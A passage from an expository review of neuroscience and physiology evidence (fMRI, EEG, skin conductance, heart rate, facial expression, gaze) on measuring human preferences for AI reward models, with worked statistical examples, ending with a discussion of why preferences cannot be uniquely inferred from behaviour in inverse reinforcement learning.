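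*The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal* (Kislov, Shestakova and colleagues, 2023) reviews the evidence on brain activity as a measure of value. A meta-analysis of 87 fMRI studies found that money, food and erotic rewards all activated the vmPFC and the ventral striatum. But a region could respond to both food and money without representing their values on the same scale. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher tested this directly and found that both regions tracked the value of food and of money, but only the vmPFC did so on a common scale. It is unclear whether that scale extends to paragraphs of text.

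EEG cannot isolate these regions, so researchers use patterns at the scalp. Frontal alpha asymmetry compares alpha-wave power over the left and right sides of the forehead. Psychologists interpret it as a sign of a tendency to approach or withdraw, and Bigne and colleagues cite a review that found it correlated with consumer preference. They also cite an experiment in which activity in the faster beta band at one frontal electrode correlated strongly with willingness to pay. Error-related potentials, covered in later sections, mark the perception of a mistake rather than a degree of liking.

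Beta waves also respond to effort. In *Using EEG to understand how our brain elaborate information in stated choice*, Cherchi, Vuong and Stergiou recorded EEG from 20 people as they chose between electric and petrol cars. They classed a choice as hard if their model gave each car a 39 to 59 per cent probability of being chosen. In their preliminary results, beta power differed between hard and easy choices, and they suggest that hard choices involve more beta activity. High beta power could therefore mean either that someone values a car highly or that they find the choice hard.

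### Surprise, salience and attention

*Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Zhu, 2026) sets three requirements for treating a brain recording as a measure of value. The recording must track value across many tasks, there must be no other quantity that explains the recording equally well, and the relationship between the recording and value must be stable across people and contexts unless the analyst models the variation.

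The best-known rival is the reward prediction error, the difference between what a person gets and what they expected:

$$\delta=r+\gamma V_{\text{new}}-V_{\text{old}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $V_{\text{new}}$ and $V_{\text{old}}$ are the values of the person's new and previous situations, and $\gamma$ discounts future rewards. Dopamine neurons fire much as this formula predicts. They fire in a burst when an animal gets an unexpected reward. Once the animal has learned that a cue predicts the reward, they fire at the cue instead, and their activity dips if the reward does not arrive.

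Suppose a labeler expects an answer worth 5 and reads one worth 7, for a prediction error of 2. After many such answers she expects 7, so another answer worth 7 produces no error, although she likes it just as much. If she instead expects an answer worth 1 and reads one worth 3, the error is again 2. A developer who mistook the prediction error signal for value would give the first answer worth 7 the same score as the answer worth 3, and would give the two answers worth 7 different scores.

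Many experiments cannot separate value from prediction error because they show items in random order. If a person always expects the average item, the prediction error when a new item appears is its value minus a constant, so the two are perfectly correlated. Experimenters can separate them by changing the expectation, for instance by announcing that the next ten items will all be good. The ventral striatum is especially ambiguous. Zhu lists it as a site of prediction errors in one passage and as evidence about value in another.

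Salience is how much something stands out, whether it is good or bad. An experiment with only neutral and attractive snacks cannot separate salience from value, since both rise together. Adding disgusting foods would help, because they should push a value signal below its neutral level but raise a salience signal.

Attention alters how the brain computes and compares values. Rangel and Clithero, in *The Computation of Stimulus Values in Simple Choice*, treat this as a complication for any simple reading of vmPFC activity. Two labelers with the same preferences could produce different signals because they looked at different answers. A joint model would need gaze data to correct for this.

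The vmPFC may also respond to an option the person doesn't pick. In *How prior preferences determine decision-making frames and biases in the human brain*, people chose between items from different categories, such as two albums from different genres. The default was the item from the category they generally preferred. The vmPFC response represented the value of the default, whichever item they chose. Activity before the items appeared also reflected a starting bias toward the default, the same kind of bias that can make a fast answer look like a strong preference. An analyst who treated the response as the value of the chosen item would be wrong whenever people rejected the default.

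### Inferring liking from activity

In most experiments, researchers know what a person is doing or feeling and look for the brain activity that accompanies it. Using brain activity as a reward signal requires reverse inference, which means inferring the feeling from the activity. This inference is less reliable the more often the same activity occurs for other reasons.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region is active in 80 per cent of trials where a person likes what she sees and in 40 per cent of other trials. If she likes half of everything she sees, Bayes' rule gives

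$$P(\text{liking}\mid\text{activity})=\frac{0.8\times0.5}{0.8\times0.5+0.4\times0.5}=0.67$$

If she likes only a fifth of what she sees, the probability that she likes an item when the region is active falls to 33 per cent, so she more likely dislikes it. If the region were active in only 10 per cent of the trials with items she dislikes, the original probability would rise from 67 to 89 per cent.

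Repeating the recording helps if the false alarms are random. With even prior odds, activity on five independent viewings of the same picture would raise the probability that she likes it to 97 per cent. But if the false alarms have a lasting cause, such as curiosity, the region will be active every time she sees the picture, and the probability will stay at 67 per cent.

Curiosity could plausibly make both brain activity and choices misleading as measures of what people like. In *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry*, 27 people could choose whether to see unpleasant images, and chose to see them in 81 per cent of trials. They reported following their curiosity more for these images than for pleasant ones. A decoder trained on pleasant images might classify the morbid ones as liked. Adding the choice data would not correct this, because curiosity affects the choice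 too.

### Predicting choices outside the fitted data

A convincing test of a brain measure is whether it predicts choices that were not used to fit the model. Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, ran an especially demanding version of this test. People looked at snack foods in a scanner without choosing anything, and made their choices later. The researchers fitted a model linking the choices to the earlier brain responses, then used it to predict choices for new foods and new people. The predictions were accurate enough for them to call the approach feasible.

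The design removes several nuisance factors, since someone who is only looking at a snack is not weighing two options or preparing to press a button. It also suits situations where no choice data exist. But the model is a decoder because it learned its weights from choices, and it would reproduce any mistakes in those choices.

Feasibility is also a low standard for a reward model, where brain data must compete with cheaper evidence. A prediction accuracy is easier to judge as a correlation. If a preference and a signal both follow normal distributions with a correlation of $\rho$, the signal correctly indicates whether the preference is above or below average with probability

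$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

| Accuracy | Correlation with preference | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.16 | 2% |
| 60% | 0.31 | 10% |
| 65% | 0.45 | 21% |
| 70% | 0.59 | 35% |

In the earlier example of a normally distributed utility difference, one extra comparison reduced the variance by about 17 per cent. A brain signal needs to be about 64 per cent accurate to match that. Leiva and colleagues describe an fNIRS experiment in which 31 people passively watched images. The average accuracy in predicting how pleasant an image was stayed below 60 per cent with data from one person and reached 65 per cent with data from five.

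These conversions assume that accuracy is measured against the true preference, but experimenters usually measure it against people's choices, which are inconsistent. In the same example, a perfect reading of the utility difference would predict only about 67 per cent of choices, so a decoder with 60 per cent accuracy would be doing rather well. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often people would repeat their own choices.

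Reported accuracy can also be misleadingly high. Leiva and colleagues warn that researchers commonly cut an EEG recording into short segments and treat each one as an independent example. Segments from the same person watching the same video resemble each other, so a network trained on some of them can classify the rest without learning anything about preference. A sound test uses only people or items that were absent from the training data.

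For a developer, the most important comparison is between measuring brain activity and asking people directly. *The role of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in automatic formation of impression and reflected impression* made this comparison for speed dating. Participants' reported impressions of faces predicted whom they would choose at the event, but activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum did not, either alone or alongside the reports. This is only one null result, and the study could have missed a small effect.

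### Forecasting markets from small samples

Brain data have done better at predicting what large groups will choose. In *When Brain Beats Behavior* (2017), Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson scanned 30 people as they decided whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in the accumbens and medial prefrontal cortex predicted each person's choices from trial to trial, but only accumbens activity forecast which projects would raise their money online weeks later.

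Kislov and colleagues tried the same approach with a restaurant chain. They scanned 22 people who had not eaten for three hours, showed them 78 dishes from a new menu, and asked which they would eat, with a voucher for one of the dishes as an incentive. The average response in part of the right ventral striatum correlated with a year of sales at 0.28, explaining about 8 per cent of the variation. A regression that also included price, weight, choices and ratings explained 33 per cent. They tested three locations in the striatum, and the 0.28 correlation comes from the one they had picked because it responded more to dishes the participants liked.

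Some forecasts from brain activity have held up better than others. In *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics* (2021), Stallen, Borg and Knutson scanned 34 people and found that accumbens activity forecast the direction of stock prices, while activity in the anterior insula forecast their turning points. They then ran a preregistered replication with 39 other people and different stocks. In their summary of the replication, they claim success only for the insula.

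*Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* (Genevsky, Tong and Knutson, 2025) compares brain activity directly with choices. It uses scans from earlier studies of crowdfunding and video viewing, along with new choices about the same items collected online.

| | Crowdfunding | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| People in the laboratory | 37 | 40 |
| People online | 2,956 | 992 |
| Variation explained by laboratory choices | 10% | 0.5% |
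| Variation explained by brain activity | 25% | 22% |
| Variation explained by both | 31% | 23% |

Brain activity clearly did better than choices here, but choices set a low standard, since those of 40 people in the laboratory were almost unrelated to those of 992 people online about the same videos. The 2025 analysis attributes this kind of mismatch to differences in participants, design and timing. A direct rating from a few hundred people online would be cheaper than 40 scans and might have done better than either the scans or the laboratory choices.

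The figures also measure how well the models fit the items they were fitted to, and the standard errors imply only about 36 projects and 32 videos. Adjusting for the number of predictors reduces the combined figures to about 25 and 14 per cent. The online participants were new, but the items were those used to fit the weights, so it is still unclear how well those weights would forecast other projects.

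Genevsky, Tong and Knutson explain their result by splitting the utility of option $o$ for person $i$ into two parts:

$$U_{io}=V_{ao}+V_{io}$$

$V_{ao}$ is an early emotional response that people share, and $V_{io}$ is particular to the individual. The hypothesis is that the accumbens mostly reflects the shared part, while the medial prefrontal cortex and the final choice also reflect personal considerations. If so, when the laboratory sample differs from the market, choices should forecast the market poorly, and forecasts from accumbens activity should lose less accuracy.

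The crowdfunding data fit this prediction. Among the quarter of online participants most similar to the laboratory sample in age, sex and other demographic traits, laboratory choices explained 19 per cent of the variation and brain activity 21 per cent. Among the least similar quarter, they explained 8 and 23 per cent. The video data are less helpful, because laboratory choices did not significantly forecast the choices of either group.

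If the explanation is right, accumbens activity could be useful to developers whose labelers differ from the people who will use an AI system. It would be less useful for learning what one user wants, because it would miss how that user differs from other people.

### How repeatable the measurements are

Measuring one person requires a signal that gives similar results each time. In 2020, Maxwell Elliott and colleagues pooled 90 experiments in which a total of about 1,000 people did the same fMRI task twice. The average test-retest reliability was about 0.4, where 0 means the differences between people are all noise and 1 means they repeat perfectly. In two further datasets, reliability in the regions each task was meant to activate ranged from 0.07 to 0.49.

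A reliability of 0.4 limits the correlation between the measurement and a person's stable level of activity to about 0.63. Someone who scores two standard deviations above average probably has a stable level about 1.3 standard deviations above average, give or take 0.8. If researchers ranked people by their responses, then scanned and ranked them again, about 37 per cent of pairs would change order. An analyst who wanted to know whether Ana values music more than Carl does would learn little from one scan of each.

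In a 2021 reply, Philip Kragel and colleagues argued that these figures apply to the average activity of single regions. Patterns that combine activity from many regions can be much more reliable, and not every use of fMRI needs stable differences between people. This is a good argument, but researchers usually train such patterns on ratings or known conditions, so most of them are decoders too.

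A reward model mostly needs a signal that reliably compares items for the same person, whereas test-retest reliability measures how consistently a signal distinguishes between people. Suppose a brain region responded twice as strongly to good answers as to bad ones in everybody. The differences between people would be small and mostly noise, so test-retest reliability would be near zero, but the region would still be an excellent guide to which answers each person prefers.

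The 2025 forecasting study reports a related measure, how closely people's brain responses to the same items agree. It was 0.44 for the accumbens and 0.27 for the medial prefrontal cortex in the crowdfunding data, and 0.41 and 0.20 in the video data. Judging by the published test statistics, these figures describe the reliability of the whole group's average response. The accumbens responses of any two people to the same crowdfunding projects would correlate at only about 0.02. Raising the reliability of the average to 0.8 would take roughly 180 people.

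So even the supposedly shared part of value is barely detectable in one person's scan. The rest of the signal could be measurement noise or real differences in taste, and measuring agreement between people cannot distinguish the two. Researchers could distinguish them by scanning each person twice with the same items. If a person's two scans matched each other much better than they matched other people's scans, the signal would contain something personal that a reward model might use.

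### Preferences that people do not report

The boldest claim for brain data is that they reveal preferences people do not report. Leiva and colleagues summarise an experiment that Keith Davis, Michiel Spapé and Tuukka Ruotsalo published in 2023. A classifier could estimate people's reported preferences for images from their brain responses. When people reported no preference for something the group preferred, their brain responses still correlated with the group's preference. Leiva and colleagues, who include Ruotsalo, conclude that this casts doubt on the reliability of explicit reports.

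A decoder could produce the same pattern without detecting any hidden preference. If a brain response depends only on how conspicuous an image is, and conspicuous images happen to be popular, a decoder trained on reports would learn to predict liking from the response. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Conspicuous image | Plain image |
|---|---|---|
| People who like it | 80% | 20% |
| People who show the brain response | 80% | 40% |
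| People the decoder classifies correctly | 68% | 56% |
| People who dislike it but whom the decoder classifies as liking it | 80% | 40% |

In this example, the brain response is the same whether or not a person likes the image, and everyone's report is correct. The decoder is still right 62 per cent of the time overall, so it appears modestly successful. Among people who say they dislike an image, it finds more "liking" when the image is the popular one, which could be mistaken for evidence that they actually share the group's preference.

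Even a brain response that did reflect individual liking should seldom outweigh a person's report. Suppose a person says she dislikes an image, and such reports are right 90 per cent of the time. Her brain shows the activity from the earlier example, which is twice as common when people like an image as when they don't. If the errors in her report and her brain signal are independent, the probability that she likes the image rises from 10 to 18 per cent. A joint model would make this small adjustment, but a decoder used in place of the report would classify her as liking the image.

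A better test would ask whether the brain response predicts something that the report and the group's preference do not. People would rate images and later make private choices with real consequences, such as which prints to take home. The analyst would then estimate

$$\text{later choice}=a+b\,(\text{report})+c\,(\text{group preference})+d\,(\text{brain response})+\text{error}$$

If brain responses reflected only random error or the image's general appeal, $d$ would be close to zero. A clearly positive $d$ would show that the response contains information about this person that her report left out. That information might only reflect curiosity, or make up for noise in the original rating that a second rating would also remove, so the analyst should include a repeated rating as well.

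Researchers could also create the gap between preference and report themselves. They could ask participants to make choices in private, then pay a randomly chosen half to hide their real preferences from an interviewer. Comparing the private choices with the predictions of a decoder trained on other people would show how often the decoder corrects a false report and how often it contradicts a true one.

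## Eye, skin, heart and face signals as measures of preference

Wristbands, chest straps and cameras are much cheaper than brain scanners, and a labeler could use them all day. Most record effects of the autonomic nervous system, which adjusts sweating, heartbeat and pupil size without conscious control. A reward model mainly needs valence (pleasantness) rather than arousal, the other dimension of feeling in the Santiago study. A signal that tracked only arousal would score an answer highly whether it delighted or infuriated the reader.

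*Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* links heart rate and facial activity to valence, and skin conductance and pupil size more to arousal. The table also includes some standard physiology.

| Signal | Bodily process | Other influences | Separates liking from disliking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | Sweat glands become more active | Effort, surprise, heat | No |
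| Pupil size | Muscles in the iris widen or narrow the pupil | Light, mental effort | No |
| Heart rate | Nerves speed up or slow down the heart | Attention, movement, breathing | Sometimes |
| Heart rate variation | The same nerves vary the time between beats | Breathing, fitness, stress | Not for a single item |
| Facial movement | Muscles move the brow, cheeks and lips | Speech, concentration, company | Partly |
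| Gaze | Muscles point the eyes | Layout, brightness, reading | Not on its own |

### Signals of intensity

Sweat glands in the palms respond to the sympathetic nerves, which prepare the body for action. No opposing set of nerves calms them down, so skin conductance is a fairly direct measure of arousal. If arousal grows with the strength of a feeling in either direction, the measurement equation is V-shaped:

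$$I=a+\lambda\,|u|+e$$

Here $u$ is how much a person values an answer, and zero means indifference. With a loading of 0.5, answers worth 3 and −3 both raise the reading by 1.5. When all the options are pleasant, such a signal looks like a measure of liking, as salience does in brain scans. This may be why some marketing experiments find higher skin conductance for the products people prefer.

Sensor readings can give the strength of a reaction but not its direction, and a choice only partly fills that gap. Suppose the readings imply a strength of 3 for answer A and 1 for answer B, and the labeler picks A. Leaving noise aside, A must be worth 3, because −3 would put it below B. But B could be worth 1 or −1, so the utility difference could be 2 or 4. To determine which, the developer would also have to ask whether B was good or bad.

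Pupil size also doesn't reliably distinguish pleasant reactions from unpleasant ones. In the 1960s the psychologist Eckhard Hess claimed that pupils widen at pleasant pictures and narrow at unpleasant ones, and market researchers tried to forecast sales from pupil size. Later experiments that controlled the brightness of the pictures found that pupils widen for both. Light affects pupils much more than emotion does, so a dark image could widen them more than an answer the labeler loves. Mental effort also widens pupils, so a labeler's pupils may respond to a confusing answer much as they would to an exciting one.

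### What the heart adds

Sympathetic nerves speed up the heart and parasympathetic nerves slow it down. The heart slows briefly when something catches a person's attention, and it tends to slow more if the thing is unpleasant. Heart rate variability takes at least a few minutes to measure well, so it could show that a labeling session was stressful, but not which of two answers the labeler preferred.

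*The heart, brain, and body of marketing* (Baldo, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2022) compared several signals in the same people. Researchers at Temple University and the market-research company Ipsos recruited 93 New Yorkers, who viewed 20 television adverts, 49 emotional images and 16 emotional video clips, and rated each for valence and arousal. The table shows the correlations across items between the group's average signal and its average rating.

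| Signal and rating | Images | Adverts | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance and arousal | 0.38, significant | 0.81, significant | 0.60, significant |
| Skin conductance and valence | −0.03 | 0.33 | −0.29 |
| Time between heartbeats and arousal | 0.23 | 0.50, significant | 0.40 |
| Time between heartbeats and valence | −0.54, significant | 0.01 | −0.87, significant |
| Frontal alpha asymmetry (EEG) and valence | 0.04 | −0.22 | −0.02 |

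Skin conductance followed arousal but not valence. Hearts slowed more for unpleasant images and videos, but not for less pleasant adverts. Baldo and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that none of the adverts was really negative. That explanation is plausible, and it would make heart rate a weaker signal for reward models, because an AI assistant's answers are probably more like adverts than disturbing film clips. If answers varied in pleasantness only a fifth as much as the videos did, and the noise stayed the same, a correlation of −0.87 would shrink to about −0.33.

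These are also averages over more than 80 people. The time between heartbeats lengthened by about 12 milliseconds for pleasant images and 21 for equally arousing unpleasant ones. The published test statistic implies that this difference varied a lot from person to person. If it follows a normal distribution, only about 69 per cent of people's hearts slowed more for the unpleasant images, even with each person's responses averaged over several images. A single heartbeat reading for a single answer would be much less reliable.

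Ipsos also had a score for how well 15 of the adverts had worked on other viewers, based on whether those viewers remembered the brand and wanted to buy it. The participants' ratings of valence and arousal did not predict this score. Heartbeat and frontal alpha asymmetry each explained 21 per cent of its variation, and 33 per cent together. Adjusting for the number of predictors reduces these figures to about 15 and 22 per cent. Baldo and colleagues conclude that the two signals complement each other, but neither one predicted the score at the 5 per cent significance level. The published test of whether two signals predict the score better than one gives a p-value of 0.09, although its F statistic of 2.17 implies about 0.16.

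### Faces

A smile or a frown seems to show whether a person likes or dislikes something, as well as how strongly. Electrodes over the brow and cheek can detect muscle contractions too small to see, and software can code visible movements from video. In a 2014 experiment, Lukas Danner and colleagues filmed people tasting samples of orange juice. When the researchers asked the tasters to show their opinions on their faces, the expressions matched their ratings well. When the researchers filmed them covertly without this instruction, the expressions revealed dislike but not liking. A deliberate expression is another kind of explicit rating, so the covert result matters more for inferring preferences that people don't report.

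Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed how well faces reveal anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They asked how often the expected expression accompanies an emotion (reliability) and how rarely it appears without that emotion (specificity). In a meta-analysis they cite of 76 studies and 4,487 people, the expected expression appeared in an average of only 22 per cent of emotional episodes, and its intensity had an average correlation of 0.31 with measures of the emotion. A facial reading with that correlation to preference would provide less information about the preference than one more comparison would.

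Most studies do not report specificity, but smiles have causes other than happiness. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 produced a Duchenne smile. This kind of smile also wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and many people consider it a sign of real happiness. All eight smiles in the smaller study occurred while the fighter was interacting with someone. A labeler working alone might be delighted by an answer and not smile.

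*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. The actors portrayed only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) with moderate reliability and specificity.

Some of the evidence for regularity comes from much larger samples. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used neural networks to analyse 45,231 videos of people's reactions from North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that differentiate emotional experiences. This is compatible with the weak correlations in the review, because a sample that large can reveal many real patterns even if each one is little help in predicting one person's reaction to one item.

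Software that codes facial movements also makes errors. Barrett and colleagues report that it agrees with human experts more than 90 per cent of the time on ideal laboratory images. Accuracy fell below 83 per cent when 38 algorithms trained on a million images were tested on less controlled pictures. Newer systems may well do better, but even perfect coding of a smile would not explain why the person smiled.

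### Does each emotion have its own bodily pattern?

A combination of bodily signals might identify an emotion even if no single signal can. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea with a meta-analysis of 202 laboratory studies that induced emotions and measured responses such as heart rate, sweating, breathing and blood pressure. The "fingerprint" hypothesis is that all instances of anger share a bodily pattern that distinguishes them from fear or sadness. The "population" hypothesis is that the body prepares for whatever the situation requires, so someone who shouts in anger will have a different pattern from someone who freezes.

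The results favour the population hypothesis. Of 35 combinations of emotion and signal with enough data, 22 showed a significant average change, so emotions affect the body, but the changes overlapped across emotions. In 16 of the 35 combinations, differences beyond sampling error accounted for at least 30 per cent of the variation between results. (The abstract gives somewhat different percentages.) The method of inducing the emotion, such as showing a film or asking people to imagine a scene, explained little of this variation. A classifier trained on the patterns detected anger fairly often, but it labelled other emotions as anger nearly as often.

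Other researchers have found more consistent patterns. In 2011 Heather Lench and colleagues published a meta-analysis that they took as support for distinct emotions. Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues (2013) disputed this in *The Hundred-Year Emotion War*. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* found recurring bodily states using an analysis that ignored which clip was playing. These states still occurred more often during some emotional clips than others. The participants were all healthy older adults. They saw the clips in the same order, so fatigue may explain part of the result.

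The failure to find fingerprints matters less for a reward model, which does not need to distinguish anger from fear if it can tell that the person dislikes an answer. Siegel and colleagues left valence and arousal to a separate report. In an intermediate calculation that may be more relevant, two latent factors accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in their table of effects, compared with five for random data of the same size. They used this result only to justify filling in missing values, which made up more than half the table, so it is weak evidence that additional bodily sensors would mostly measure the same few states again. It also does not show that either factor is valence.

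The choice of test material can also make decoders look better than they are. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* describes how researchers typically pick film clips, music or scenarios that separate the emotions as clearly as possible. A decoder that succeeds on such material may do much worse on ordinary paragraphs of text.

### When the same reading means different things

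In the Temple study, people's hearts slowed more when they saw unpleasant images. In a 2013 experiment by Wendy Maxian and colleagues, the logos of well-loved brands produced prolonged slowing. Both the images and the logos may have slowed the heart by holding people's attention. Because the loading of heart slowing on liking is negative for the images and positive for the logos, a decoder trained on the images would classify the best-loved logos as disliked.

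This is a failure of measurement invariance. Skin conductance may be another example, since it rose with pleasantness among the travellers in Santiago but was not clearly related to valence in New York. Loadings can also change during a single session. Skin responses usually weaken as people get used to a task, so a labeler's hundredth answer may produce a smaller response than her first, even if she likes it just as much. Developers could check for this by repeating a few items at the start and end of each session.

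To test for invariance between settings, an analyst needs several indicators in each. Suppose she has a choice index, a rating, heart slowing and skin conductance for both the images and the logos. In setting $g$, indicator $k$ follows

$$I_{kg}=a_{kg}+\lambda_{kg}\,z+e_{kg}$$

She first fits the model with separate loadings for each setting, then with equal loadings, letting the variance of preferences differ between settings in both fits. Requiring equal loadings always lowers the log-likelihood somewhat. If the loadings are equal, twice the drop will exceed 7.8 only about 5 per cent of the time in large samples. This threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of indicators, because one of the equality restrictions only puts preferences in the two settings in the same units. If the log-likelihood drops by 10, twice the drop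 is 20, so she can conclude that at least one loading differs.

She can then free one loading at a time. If freeing the loading of heart slowing restores the fit, she can let it differ between the settings and use the other three indicators to compare them. This approach, which psychometricians call partial invariance, assumes that the other three loadings are stable. As with Ana and Carl, the data can show that loadings have changed relative to each other, but not that all of them have stayed the same.

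If the loadings are equal for images and logos, a researcher can test whether people prefer one image to another more strongly than they prefer one logo to another. To test whether they like the logos more than the images overall, she also needs equal baselines, which she can check in the same way. The baselines for heart rate would differ if, for example, people sat to view the images and stood to view the logos.

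The same problem arises between cultures. Research on emotion usually treats a wide-eyed, gasping face as the expression of fear, but Barrett and colleagues report that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret it as anger or a threat. A decoder trained on faces labelled by annotators from one culture will learn their interpretation. These findings only cover how people interpret faces. Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured spontaneous facial movements during emotional events in small, remote societies, so nobody knows whether the expressions themselves are the same across cultures.

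### Looking and choosing

People tend to look longer at the option they end up choosing. But looking at an option may also make people more likely to choose it, so gaze may be a worse indicator of preference than it seems.

The attentional drift-diffusion model, which Ian Krajbich and colleagues published in 2010, describes how this could happen. It lets the drift depend on where the person is looking:

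$$v_{\text{looking at A}}=u_A-\theta u_B,\qquad v_{\text{looking at B}}=\theta u_A-u_B$$

The parameter $\theta$ is the weight on the option the person is not looking at. If $\theta$ is 1, gaze has no effect and the model is the same as the ordinary one. Krajbich and colleagues estimated it at about 0.3 for choices between snacks.

Someone who spends a share $g$ of the time looking at A has an average drift of

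$$\bar v=\big[g+\theta(1-g)\big]u_A-\big[(1-g)+\theta g\big]u_B$$

Suppose a labeler values answers A and B at 3 each, but A contains a colourful chart and gets 60 per cent of her looking time. With $\theta$ at 0.3, the average drift towards A is 0.42. If the boundary is 1 and her gaze switches quickly between the answers, she picks A about 70 per cent of the time.

An analyst who treated gaze as a passive indicator would infer a preference that does not exist. The choices alone imply a utility difference of 0.42. The decisions take about 0.95 seconds on average, so the labeler looks at A for about 0.19 seconds longer than at B. With the loading from Ben's shopping trip, half a second per unit of utility, this implies a difference of 0.38. In a joint model, the similar estimates would count as stronger evidence of a preference, but the chart attracted her gaze and her gaze changed her choice.

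Gaze has the opposite effect when both options are bad. If the answers were worth −3 each, the extra looking would reduce the probability of choosing A to about 30 per cent. Carrie Armel and colleagues tested this prediction in 2008 by controlling how long each food stayed on a screen. Seeing a food for longer made people more likely to choose it if it was appealing and less likely if it was unappealing. This is good evidence that looking can influence choices, because the experimenters controlled the viewing times. The reversal also means that, if the model is right, gaze and choices together contain information about the zero point of utility, which ordinary comparisons do not determine.

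The influence of gaze on choice breaks the conditional independence that the usual joint model assumes. A model that allowed for both directions of influence would use

$$P(\text{choice}\mid z,\text{gaze})\;f(\text{gaze}\mid z,\text{layout})$$

The first part of the model lets gaze affect the choice, and the second lets preference and layout affect gaze. Leaving preference out of the second part would discard any information gaze carries about value. To estimate the equations, a developer could put the chart in a randomly chosen answer, provided the chart affected only where people looked and not how useful they found the answer.

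In a comparison of models of consumer choice, those based on facial expressions and on EEG predicted purchases about as well as conventional data did. The eye-tracking model predicted them better, and combining the signals improved the predictions further. But good predictions from gaze don't show that it measures preference well. Footage of shoppers reaching for a product would predict purchases almost perfectly, yet it would reveal little about their preferences that the purchases didn't.

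Hancock and colleagues use gaze data to model how a person decides. In their main model, decision field theory, the person compares the options on one attribute at a time, such as price, then moves to another. Gaze data can help estimate how much attention each attribute gets, separately from how much the person cares about it. Adding eye-tracking data substantially improved both this model and an ordinary choice model when people chose accommodation. In a simulator task where drivers judged whether a gap in traffic was large enough, linking gaze and stress measurements to the decision process improved the model more than adding them in simpler ways.

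Comparing written answers is very different from choosing snacks or judging gaps in traffic. A labeler has to look at a long answer for longer just to read it, and she may reread a passage because she admires it, doubts it or did not understand it. Gaze-based reward models, covered in a later section, have to account for answer length and these different reasons for rereading.

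## Telling preferences from mistakes

The models in earlier sections mostly treat mistakes as random, assuming that a person usually picks what she values more and sometimes slips. But people also make mistakes in consistent directions, such as putting off work they care about or smoking when they would rather not. More data averages out random slips but makes a consistent mistake look more like a preference. To correct for it, an analyst needs to know how the person gets from what she wants to what she does, and usually has to learn this from the same choices used to infer her preferences.

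### Any preference can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a person's reward function from behaviour. They split a person into a reward function $R$, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of her skills and biases. Together they must satisfy

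$$p(R)=\pi$$

where $\pi$ is what she would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know $\pi$ exactly, so further observation cannot help. Every reward function still fits, because some planner will produce $\pi$ from it. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs $\pi$.

Consider a chess player who wins most of her games.

| What she wants | How she decides |
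|---|---|
| To win | Plans ahead, with some blunders |
| To lose | Plans in the same way, but for the opposite of her goal |
| Nothing | Makes the same moves whatever she wants |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | Picks the move with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly the moves she makes | Picks the move with the lowest immediate reward |

All five descriptions predict every move she will make, but an AI system that acted on the wrong one might help her lose. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the AI system does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

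Scientists often settle such questions by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description. Suppose the shortest program for the chess player's moves is 10,000 bits long. No program for a reward function and a planner can be much shorter, because adding a brief instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns it into a program for the moves. Each of the last three descriptions in the table needs only the program for her moves and a few extra lines, perhaps 100 bits. A realistic description must also specify which moves were blunders. If that brings it to 10,500 bits, a rule that halves the probability for every extra bit favours each degenerate description over the realistic one by a factor of $2^{400}$.

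The claim that realistic descriptions are longer is only a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out how much detail such descriptions need. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay, and this effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what counts as rational also vary between cultures, and sometimes change when someone hears a new argument. These details make the conjecture plausible, but the case that she wants to lose does not depend on it. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a few bits, so we cannot use simplicity to determine whether she wants to win or lose.

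These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the realistic description is one character long. Goals can make behaviour shorter to describe. Someone who finds her usual bakery closed will walk to another, and a program that contains the goal of buying bread is shorter than a list of her movements. But the description in which she wants nothing can use the same program without calling any part of it a preference. To find the goal, the analyst has to look inside the program and decide which part counts as a preference.

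People judge each other's preferences all the time, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Reward models rely on one, because the Bradley-Terry formula treats people as planners who make only random mistakes.

Weaker assumptions can rule out some of the absurd descriptions. If everyone has the same planner but different goals, the planner can't ignore the goals, because then everyone would behave identically. Assuming that people tend to get what they want rules out the description in which the chess player wants to lose. But both assumptions allow the description in which she wants to make exactly the moves she makes, and so never makes a mistake. To rule that out, the analyst has to assume something about which choices are mistakes.

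### When the model of the chooser is wrong

The choice of assumptions can reverse the conclusion even in simple cases. In a 2017 essay on IRL, Steinhardt and Evans describe a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. Suppose the finished task is worth 2 to her and the work is worth $-1$, but she gives everything after today 60 per cent of its full weight. Working today is worth $-1+0.6\times2=0.2$ to her. Working tomorrow seems to be worth $0.6\times(2-1)=0.6$, so she waits. She makes the same comparison every day until the last, when she does the work because the alternative is never finishing.

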